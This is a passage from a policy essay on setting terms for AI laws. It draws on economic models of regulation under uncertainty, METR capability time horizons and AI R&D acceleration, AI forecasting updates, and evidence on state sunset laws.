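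That gain exists only if the government can withdraw AI when it proves harmful. If a freeze prevented it from acting in the second period, the same trial would lose 10 and then another 9, for a total of −19. The claim that society learns about AI by using it is a good argument for letting developers release products, but it is also an argument against a freeze that continues after society has learned whether AI is harmful.

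If nobody can undo adoption, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists bolder. An optimistic government that puts the probability of harm at 30 per cent would adopt fully if it could learn nothing. With learning by doing, it does best to start at about 81 per cent of full use, since a smaller start leaves less to regret. A mildly pessimistic government, at 42 per cent, would otherwise adopt nothing, but it does best to start at about 46 per cent in order to learn. These figures are calculated from the model's payoffs, because some of the threshold formulas in the January 2024 manuscript do not follow from those payoffs. Under lab learning, governments never have a reason to adopt early to gain information.

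Gans thinks lab learning works when a product behaves the same way in the market as in the test, as with drugs and building codes. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, generative AI might at first demotivate students by making assessment harder, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short trial would catch only the first effect and could hold back a useful product. A trial can also miss harms. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a trial but have wider effects on behaviour once everyone uses it.

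The model includes the optimistic assumption that governments always recognize a harmful technology within one period of full use, even without a reporting duty or an investigation.

### Limited tests before wide release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, take a middle position in which evidence comes from use, but a small group of users may be enough to supply it. If a developer releases a system to n people, the chance that the release produces information is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees it and a lower α gives small tests a higher chance. If κ is 10,000 and α is one half, a test on 100 people has a 10 per cent chance of producing information, and a test on 2,500 has a 50 per cent chance.

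The developer bears only one person's share of the system's side effects and is more optimistic about them than the public is. Without regulation, it tests on too many people and releases systems that do more harm than good. The usual economic remedy is to tax the harm, but this is difficult when the developer's beliefs differ from the public's. If the tax equals the actual damage, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and goes ahead. If the tax depends on expected damage, the regulator must correct for the developer's optimism, which it cannot observe, and the developer gains by pretending to be pessimistic.

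Limits on the number of users avoid the problem, because the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. In the first stage, the regulator either approves full release or caps the size of the test. In the second, after seeing the results, it either permits full release or orders a withdrawal. In the paper's model, this approach achieves the best possible outcome, even when limited liability protects developers from paying for large damages. If the expected harm is low at the start, the regulator imposes no restriction.

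When the test produces no information, the regulator falls back on its original estimate, which was unfavourable enough to require a test, and keeps the system off the market. Missing evidence therefore counts against the developer. A restriction with a sunset would instead lapse if the legislature could not agree on what the evidence showed, so missing evidence would help the developer.

The result depends on two assumptions that may fail for AI: that a system withdrawn after the test does no further harm, and that a few thousand users can reveal an effect on a whole society. The model partly allows for this by leaving some uncertainty after the test, but the paper's own example, political polarisation, seems hard to detect in a group of 2,500.

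### When the developer knows more than the regulator

In the models discussed so far, everyone sees the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, instead assume that the company learns more than the regulator, is more willing to take risks, and cannot undo what it has developed or deployed. They then look for the rule that does best in the worst case across everything the company might know.

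The worst case is called "weak optimism". A company pushes a technology forward, nothing goes wrong, and it becomes a little more confident. Its confidence is always just high enough to justify the next step by its own standards, but never high enough to satisfy the regulator. The company is learning rationally and honestly, yet this leads it further into danger. The pattern fits rare, enormous harms, because the absence of a catastrophe is mildly reassuring even just before one happens. Small differences in risk aversion can matter a lot. In one example with a simple tax and no hard limit, a regulator with a risk-aversion score of 2 faces a bounded worst-case loss if the company's score is 1.6, but an unlimited one if it is 1.4.

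Their solution is to let the company act freely up to a hard limit, such as a number of users or an amount of development, and to move the limit as the regulator's own information changes. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it ran the project itself with only its own information. If the company stops earlier because of private bad news, the regulator would have wanted to stop too, since it is the more cautious of the two. If the company reaches the limit, it must stop, whatever it believes. Either way, the regulator does at least as well as it would by running the project itself. Subsidies inside the limit make things worse because they encourage the company to continue after bad news.

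Nothing in this scheme expires on a set date. A sunset would lift the limit after three years, whether or not the regulator had learned anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo contrast drug trials, where each new group of patients adds to the evidence in a well-understood way, with AI, where it is unclear what people will learn from the next generation of models about later ones. For a technology like AI, the limit might hardly change unless the regulator paid to learn more.

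The paper admits that planning for the worst case is not often a good guide to policy, but defends it here because the worst case is both plausible and very bad. Its results cover the form of the limit but not how strict it should be, which is most of what a legislature would argue about.

### What the disagreement means for a term

| Model | Source of evidence | Can society undo adoption? | What should change the rule |
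|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time without a disaster | Not always | A date, or a disaster |
| Gans | Use, or laboratory study | Both cases | A sign of harm |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited test | Yes | The test result |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Development, with the company learning more | No | The regulator's own information |

If a legislature bans AI tutors in schools for three years, it will know more when the ban expires if researchers can learn the tutors' effects from laboratory studies or from other countries. But if the effects appear only in its own classrooms, it will know as little as before, and the original reason for the ban will also justify renewing it. Allowing the tutors in some schools would provide the missing evidence, though it would cause some harm if they turn out to be bad.

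Developers can discover other abilities by testing before release. Winter and Bullock mention Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A limit on public release need not slow learning about abilities like this, though a ban on building such models would. There may also be dangers that neither testing nor release can safely reveal, and only a hard limit helps much against those. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote computer scientists who expect safety tests on sufficiently capable planning systems to be either dangerous or uninformative.

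Setting the same term for all AI laws is therefore hard to defend. A restriction on use may need exceptions that generate evidence, while a restriction on release can last longer without preventing lawmakers from learning.

A freeze on lawmaking restricts neither the use nor the testing of AI, so it doesn't reduce the amount of evidence in the world, an advantage its supporters could make more of. But companies may hold that evidence. If the freeze also blocks reporting duties, the gap between what companies and governments know will probably widen. Koh and Sanguanmoo's hard limit is meant to guard against that gap.

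### Paying to learn

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) distinguishes between doing nothing and spending money to learn while a company waits to adopt AI. In the model, the company can deploy a full system now, which earns money immediately but captures only part of any later improvement in the technology. It can wait at no cost and decide next period. Or it can run a pilot, which costs a little and earns nothing directly but builds know-how that makes later deployment more profitable.

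Greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of both the pilot and waiting, but not of deploying now. The pilot still beats waiting only when the know-how it provides adds more to the expected value of the later decision than the pilot costs. In one of Tewari's examples, a system installed today would capture 20 per cent of future improvement, making the pilot worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying now −0.098. If the system could capture 80 per cent, deploying now would be the best choice, worth 0.358. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and describes the numbers as illustrative.

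For a legislature, passing a comprehensive AI code is like deploying a system, and creating a reporting duty or a government testing office is like running a pilot. The share of improvement that a system captures corresponds to the share of future AI that a statute still covers sensibly without amendment. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done badly on this measure because, as Winter and Bullock point out, it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, apparently after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

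A legislature differs from a company in several ways that limit the comparison. A company that waits gives up some profit, and the value of waiting in Tewari's model is never negative, but a legislature that waits may be letting people come to harm. The company also pays for its own pilot and can end it at will, whereas a legislature makes other people pay for a reporting duty and needs votes to repeal it. Once the pilot is over, the company can decide what to do, while a legislature may still deadlock even if it has learned what it wanted to know.

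The test for a pilot still applies here if the calculation includes those problems. In the earlier example of the $60 million obligation, with a 35 per cent probability of harm, waiting was worth $14 million to a legislature certain to learn the truth and act on it. If the chance of doing both is only 30 per cent, waiting is worth $4.2 million. If a testing office raised that chance to 80 per cent, waiting would be worth $11.2 million, which is $7 million more than waiting without the office. Because acting at once was worth $10 million, the office would have to cost less than $1.2 million for "wait and study" to beat passing the law.

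### Keeping the option or building the means to use it

Rinehart, who compares regulators to holders of a real option, thinks the best response to a widening gap between technology and law is often to wait. In his view, AI would still be governed in the meantime. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, alongside court cases on algorithmic discrimination and an open investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. He argues that a new statute is only one way to govern, and often the least efficient one in a fast-moving industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly challenges the "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong" view that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking.

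A count of documents doesn't show how much they cover or whether anyone enforces them. Recalls and lawsuits mostly follow the harm, which is fine for a faulty product but much less so for damage that nobody can repair. Rinehart acknowledges that keeping a regulator's options open creates legal uncertainty for companies, but he answers that hasty state laws would be worse. He also says that the federal government should handle speculative risks and that, for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. This last point is a problem for a policy of just waiting, because someone has to do the detecting.

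Winter and Bullock share much of his scepticism about early rules. One of their examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They call holding back on rules while building the capacity to regulate "radical optionality". The strategy rests on the short time in which AI might transform the economy and the long time it takes to build capacity. It also assumes that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them, and that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.

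The main argument against Rinehart is that governments build capacity slowly, so one that starts when the danger is obvious will start too late. Winter and Bullock would have companies publish some safety information and report more sensitive details confidentially to a federal agency, with independent audits to follow. They also want definitions that an agency can update and much more money for staff. They note that Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

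They apply the same reasoning to a freeze. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so they expect it would neither reverse a broad ban on state AI laws nor follow the ban with substantial federal rules. They think Congress should decide on a federal approach to each problem before overriding state laws, even if it decides to leave the problem unregulated.

Winter and Bullock's own proposal has weak points too. They accept that the capacity may never be needed, and that most of it will have been redundant if progress in AI stalls. They think the stakes are so high that even a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money would be acceptable. But that reasoning would approve nearly any measure with some chance of helping, so it gives little guidance about which ones to choose. They themselves are unpersuaded when advocates of strict precaution argue from the possibility of infinite harm. Their defence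 is that their measures cost mainly public money and barely slow innovation, which may be true of a reporting duty for five companies. But experts and political attention are scarcer than money, and a legislature that uses them here cannot use them elsewhere.

Light duties can also grow heavier. The essay's programme moves from publication and reporting to audits, which it describes as "not quite as light-touch". It also argues that regulatory regimes are harder to undo than people expect. If so, that applies to reporting regimes too, and companies have reason to worry about what a modest duty will become in ten years. A sunset would limit that risk, but it might also end reporting just when the information mattered most. A renewable term with a cap on who must report and how often may be a reasonable compromise.

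The broader version of this worry, which Winter and Bullock call the hammer objection, is that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) repeats in his shorter article that he cannot promise nobody will abuse these powers. The pair rely on oversight by elected officials, and they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because governments might misuse them. They see the US government's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts as an example of such misuse. Governments can also lose capacity. One reader replied to Bullock that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which would make it harder to keep an expert staff. Another reader observed that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option. Radical optionality gives governments better information for that decision, but it doesn't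 set a threshold for acting.

Both camps oppose a comprehensive AI code at present, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. Their practical disagreement is about whether existing agencies, with their current powers, would notice a serious problem in time. If they would, new reporting duties add little. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since in most of the models good decisions depend on information that a developer is likely to get first.

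### Adaptive regulation as the default

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* takes a third position, a middle course in which regulators start with a rule and keep revising it. The paper bases this default on four features that new technologies often share. Early information is poor and the technology keeps changing, so regulators should review the rule periodically. Some outcomes may be extreme, so regulators should first specify those outcomes and then use scenarios to prepare for them. People also react to regulation by evading it or campaigning against it, so regulators should plan to cope with harms as well as prevent them.

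The models mostly support the first part of this advice, provided that the timing of reviews matches the speed of learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a year without a disaster lowers the probability of disaster from 20 per cent to 19.2 per cent, which would leave almost nothing to discuss at an annual review. If the average wait for a disaster were two years, the probability would fall to about 13 per cent, and an annual review would be well worthwhile. The advice suits extreme outcomes less well. Revision corrects a mistake after it becomes apparent, which is too late if the first sign is the catastrophe, so an adaptive rule for that kind of risk would still need a hard limit.

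Reviews also need consequences. The paper *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes a written learning plan for each rule and scheduled review points that are "nonbinding". Nonbinding reviews leave room for judgement, but they also let officials complete every review without changing anything. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* makes this criticism of the European Union's system, which it says can detect problems but not respond to them. It calls for modular rules, real-time monitoring and several triggers instead of one. With modular rules, a legislature could replace an outdated definition without reopening the whole statute.

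Reopening a statute is a political decision, whatever the evidence. In the recent debate over revising the EU's AI Act, opponents of revision warned that giving in to American pressure could undermine protections they had fought for. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) says that some rules endure and others change "as the general political climate changes". In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the limit changes only when the regulator learns something. A real limit could change because a different party won an election, or stay the same because the people who fought for it fear that any revision would weaken it. Writing the trigger for revision into the law would reduce that danger, provided legislators can specify in advance what officials should measure and how quickly it is likely to change.

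## Capability measurements and forecasts: how much changes while a rule binds

Anyone who sets a term for an AI law has to guess how much AI will advance before the term ends. The best-known measure for making that guess comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

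METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve in which the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

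A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for many purposes. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For 80 per cent, the bracket equals one quarter, so the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is one half. A legislature worried about an AI system that breaks into networks should watch the 50 per cent horizon, because an attacker can try again. If it is deciding whether AI may replace a human check, it needs the horizon for 80 per cent or a still higher success rate. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks.

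### From doubling times to legal terms

METR originally estimated that time horizons double about every seven months. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The change left the estimated long-run doubling time at about 196 days but cut the estimate for models since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, or a little over four months (METR 2026).

Those two rates give very different answers about how much AI would change under the two bans on state laws.

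| Doubling time | Over three years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | About 5 doublings, or 35-fold | About 17 doublings, or 145,000-fold |
| Four months | 9 doublings, or 512-fold | 30 doublings, or a billion-fold |

If a model has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, then after three years at the slower rate its successors would complete half of the tasks that take a person 14 weeks. At the faster rate, those tasks would take a person about four years. The ten-year column is harder to interpret because even the slower rate leads to tasks that would take one person more than a thousand working years. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that nobody could easily split among many people, and few if any tasks of that length exist. The measure therefore stops being meaningful well before a ten-year law expires. The error from choosing the wrong row also compounds, from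 15-fold over three years to 7,000-fold over ten.

A legislature could also start from the amount of change it will tolerate. If it wanted to review a rule after three doublings, the review would come after 21 months at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. But nobody knows how many doublings a given rule can go through before it needs changing, and the number surely differs between rules. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a system with a four-year horizon as for one with a two-day horizon, but a statute that lists approved testing methods could be out of date after one doubling.

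METR also has trouble measuring the most capable models. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it has warned on its page that readings above 16 hours are unreliable because the set contains too few tasks that hard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results on 20 November and reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

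### Acceleration inside one company

The table assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) presents evidence that progress at one leading company has sped up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

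The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4.

METR's rough guess is that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but have to trust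 METR's explanation of it. Congress could subpoena the evidence, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests it should. He also points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration shows up clearly only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so a regulator without access to them would learn of a change in pace late.

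*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that to double the pace of progress, AI would have to speed up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, then in a standard economic model labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic employees informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

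Self-reports like these deserve some suspicion, because the answers depend heavily on the question. In METR's May survey (2026), participants typically said that AI had made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They were not using Anthropic's newest internal models, so their answers do not contradict Cotra.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread opened in 2024), doubts that AI assistance explains the trend. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents for this faster rise, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores show a similar break, but only in late 2025. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit later.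 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this reading some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and its case that AI is the main cause today is largely in the redacted material.

For a legislature, the disagreement is about whether the pace of change will keep accelerating. After a one-off gain in speed, change is faster but steady, and the legislature can allow for it by setting a shorter fixed term. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a term that suits 2027 could already be too long in 2028.

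### Forecasts that moved within one term

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow how they change. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, although their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026 two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent.

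By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that companies would rather keep than their human programmers (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR's shorter doubling time was much of the reason. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

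Less than three months later they made the largest revision of the year, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November. It forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They all now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

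The biggest influence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. The group read it as evidence that AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of that happening by November 2026 at under 4 per cent. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched the new figure, the median date for the milestone was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

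Much of this revision therefore depends on one report whose key evidence is secret, and the group warns that it published quickly and may have made errors. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, the February date loses most of its support, while the dates from the simpler methods lose less. One of those methods assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up further, and it still puts the milestone in July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty about its inputs.

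Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by August. He acknowledges in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this did not happen, although the doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute.

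All of these changes happened within 19 months, about half of a three-year term. They matter little for a ten-year law, because nearly all of these dates fall early in its term, but they matter a lot for a three-year law. If Congress had enacted the draft ban of June 2026 at the end of that year, the ban would run to the end of 2029. On the August forecast, AI had about an even chance of overtaking the best human researchers by the end of the ban's second year. On the November forecast, it will probably do so in the first year. The drafters could not have known this in June, and the forecasters did not expect it in August.

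### What task tests miss

METR's tasks are less messy than real work because they are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can score most of them. METR writes that its human times reflect how long a task would take a new hire or freelancer who lacks an experienced employee's background. It also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. Horizons probably differ between fields by several orders of magnitude. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people constantly share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

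METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers far more easily than on choosing a research direction.

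Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most detailed case for slower change. He compares the horizons that people infer from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If each takes four months, real work would trail the benchmarks by some 20 months and would still catch up with today's scores within a three-year term. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, which is a bigger problem for the fast forecasts. If that continues, a term based on benchmark doublings will be too short. But four months is a brief period, and work inside an AI company may not resemble the work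 that most laws concern.

None of these figures measures how widely people use AI, but revenue gives a rough idea. In spring 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. Adoption can also make AI's effects harder to measure. METR (2026) tried to repeat an experiment that timed software developers with and without AI, but more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI.

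These tests are an even poorer measure of harm. A slight improvement in finding software flaws may create an urgent problem for the law, while a 30-fold gain in writing spreadsheets may create none. Legislators who want to use a capability score as a trigger will face this difficulty.

### How often to look again

A simple model can illustrate how the speed of change relates to the time between reviews, though nobody has measured its inputs for any AI law. Suppose a rule fits the world perfectly on the day it takes effect. AI and its uses then change unpredictably, so a gap opens between the rule and the world and wanders at random. Each year adds s to the variance of the gap, so after t years the average squared gap is s × t. Each squared unit costs society c a year, so a gap twice as wide does four times the damage. A review costs K and closes the gap.

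With a review every T years, the damage over one cycle adds up to c × s × T²/2. Dividing by T and adding the cost of the review gives the cost per year:

K/T + c × s × T/2

Longer intervals shrink the first part and enlarge the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

T = √(2K / (c × s))

If K is $8 million and c × s is $1 million, the best interval is four years, which costs $2 million a year in reviews and $2 million a year in misfit. If the variance quadruples, the best interval halves to two years. The table shows the cost of other intervals.

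| Review every | Yearly cost, original variance | Yearly cost, quadrupled variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 3 years | $4.2 million | $8.7 million |
| 4 years | $4.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 10 years | $5.8 million | $20.8 million |

If a legislature cannot tell which column applies, choosing three years raises the cost by at most 8 per cent over the best interval. Choosing ten years raises it by 45 per cent in the calm case and 160 per cent in the turbulent one. The three-year result depends on the invented numbers, but the penalty for extreme intervals is more general. When an interval is several times too long or too short, the cost rises roughly in proportion to the error, so a legislature unsure of the speed of change is better off avoiding the extremes.

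The gap may also grow steadily in one direction, as it would if every doubling of capability made a definition a little more obsolete. If it widens by v a year, the yearly cost is K/T + c × v² × T²/3, and the best interval is the cube root of 3K / (2c × v²). Doubling the speed then cuts a four-year interval to about two and a half years. If the gap instead moves randomly and the same surprises arrive twice as fast, the variance per year doubles rather than quadruples, and the four-year interval falls to about 2.8 years. On this arithmetic, METR's finding would justify shortening a review interval by about a third if the gap between law and world grows as fast as benchmark scores, which Naam's figures give some reason to doubt.

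Steady drift has a simpler remedy than review because legislators can plan for it. A statute could raise a cost threshold by a set percentage each year, and officials would not need to review the threshold until the trend changed. Reviews are worth the effort mainly for surprises, such as the one that overturned the August forecasts.

The cost K has to include what each review costs firms as well as what officials spend. When a rule comes up for review, companies pay lawyers to follow the process, postpone products whose legal position is unclear, and may have to rebuild their compliance systems. These costs recur with every review, even one that changes little, whereas the ordinary cost of obeying the rule does not depend on how often legislators review it. Suppose that officials bear $2 million of the $8 million and firms bear $6 million. A legislature that counted only its own costs would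 review the rule every two years instead of every four, raising the true yearly cost from $4 million to $5 million. A legislature could also try to reduce K, for example by limiting a review to a few definitions and announcing the date well ahead.

The model also assumes that every review closes the gap. If only half of them do, because the legislature deadlocks or doesn't act on the officials' advice, the best interval in the original example falls from four years to about 2.3, and the yearly cost rises from $4 million to almost $7 million. More frequent reviews make up for some of the failures, but a legislature would gain more by making reviews more likely to close the gap. A sunset might do that by forcing a decision, but it would also raise K, since firms would have to prepare for the rule to expire.

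## Statistical studies of sunset laws

Since 1976, American states have been testing whether expiry dates make legislatures reconsider their decisions. Colorado passed the first general sunset law that year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, had refined and popularised the idea. By 1981, 36 states had adopted sunset laws.

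A typical sunset law gives each government agency or licensing board an end date, four to twelve years away. Before that date, according to Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015), legislative staff or state auditors interview the board's members, its employees and the profession it oversees, and review its accounts, minutes and complaint records. They then recommend renewing the board, changing it, merging it with another or letting it end. In Texas, a commission also holds public hearings, and an agency closes automatically unless the legislature acts (Knee Regulatory Research Center, *There Goes the Sun*, 2026). The commission reviewed 13 state bodies in the 2024–2025 cycle.

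State sunset reviews mostly examine organisations, while the AI proposals concern duties and prohibitions. A ban on state AI laws has no staff to interview and no complaint file, and its reviewers would have to guess what states would have done without it. The states' experience with sunset reviews is therefore better evidence of how legislatures behave at a deadline than of how much a review of an AI rule or freeze would reveal.

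### How often a deadline ends anything

Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) reports a 1988–89 survey of the states that had adopted sunset laws. Some agencies had closed, but Kearney gives more weight to the many changes that reviews made in others. Daniels (1994), in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, uses Kearney's figures to put the closures at more than 325 by January 1989. Common Cause had already counted 271 in 1982, so roughly five-sixths of the closures came in the first six years. The early reviews seem to have dealt with the easy cases. Closing agencies didn't necessarily shrink government, since Florida closed 90 under its law and created 104 new ones.

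Baugus and Bose collected later results from 11 states.

| State | Years | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 2012 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 2012 | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Six other states | 2007–2014 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| All | | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio reviews an unusually large number of small boards and ad hoc committees, and without Ohio the share falls to 11 per cent. But many of the boards that survive are changed. In a small and admittedly unscientific sample of reports, Baugus and Bose found that seven of twelve renewals came with significant changes or recommendations. In Maryland, for instance, reviewers concluded that the state should keep regulating electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, but that there were too few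 of them to support a separate board. The legislature moved the board's work to a committee under the nursing board.

Surviving a sunset review is weak evidence that an agency should be kept. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and constituent support can easily resist change. If so, reviews may be more likely to close agencies that lack influence and support than agencies that are useless.

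Many states decided that sunset reviews cost too much. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) describes a 2001 survey in which 32 states had tried a sunset process and half of those had dropped it. South Carolina dropped its process in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than the closures brought in. Daniels reports that most states that had dropped out by 1990 had legislatures that lacked the staff for serious evaluation. A legislature that put a sunset on an AI law would need people who understand AI when the law came up for review, and they would be harder to find than people who can audit a licensing board.

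### Spending, rules and growth

Sunset laws might still save money by making surviving agencies more careful. A Nevada study that Baugus and Bose cite estimated that reviews in Texas had saved $783.7 million over 27 years at a cost of $28.6 million, or $27 for every dollar spent. The figure comes from official estimates of what each proposed bill would cost or save. It attributes the savings from a change to the sunset process even if the legislature would have made that change anyway.

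*The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* (Waller, 2009) compares spending and public employment across states. In a simple comparison, which Baugus and Bose quote, states with sunset laws spent slightly less, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Waller still concludes overall that sunset states spend less while providing more services. He attributes this to legislators watching officials more closely, because the effect is strongest where the law requires reviews of all agencies. The two results suggest that the estimated saving depends on how the analysis adjusts for other differences between states.

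In *State Regulatory Review*, Sobel and Dove (2012) estimated how 15 features of each state's law-making process, such as sunsets, cost-benefit tests and voter initiatives, related to six measures of the amount of regulation. Sunsets were the only feature associated with less regulation on all six measures. But three of those six results pass only a loose test of statistical significance, and two of the measures were available for just 28 states, which is very few for estimating 15 separate relationships.

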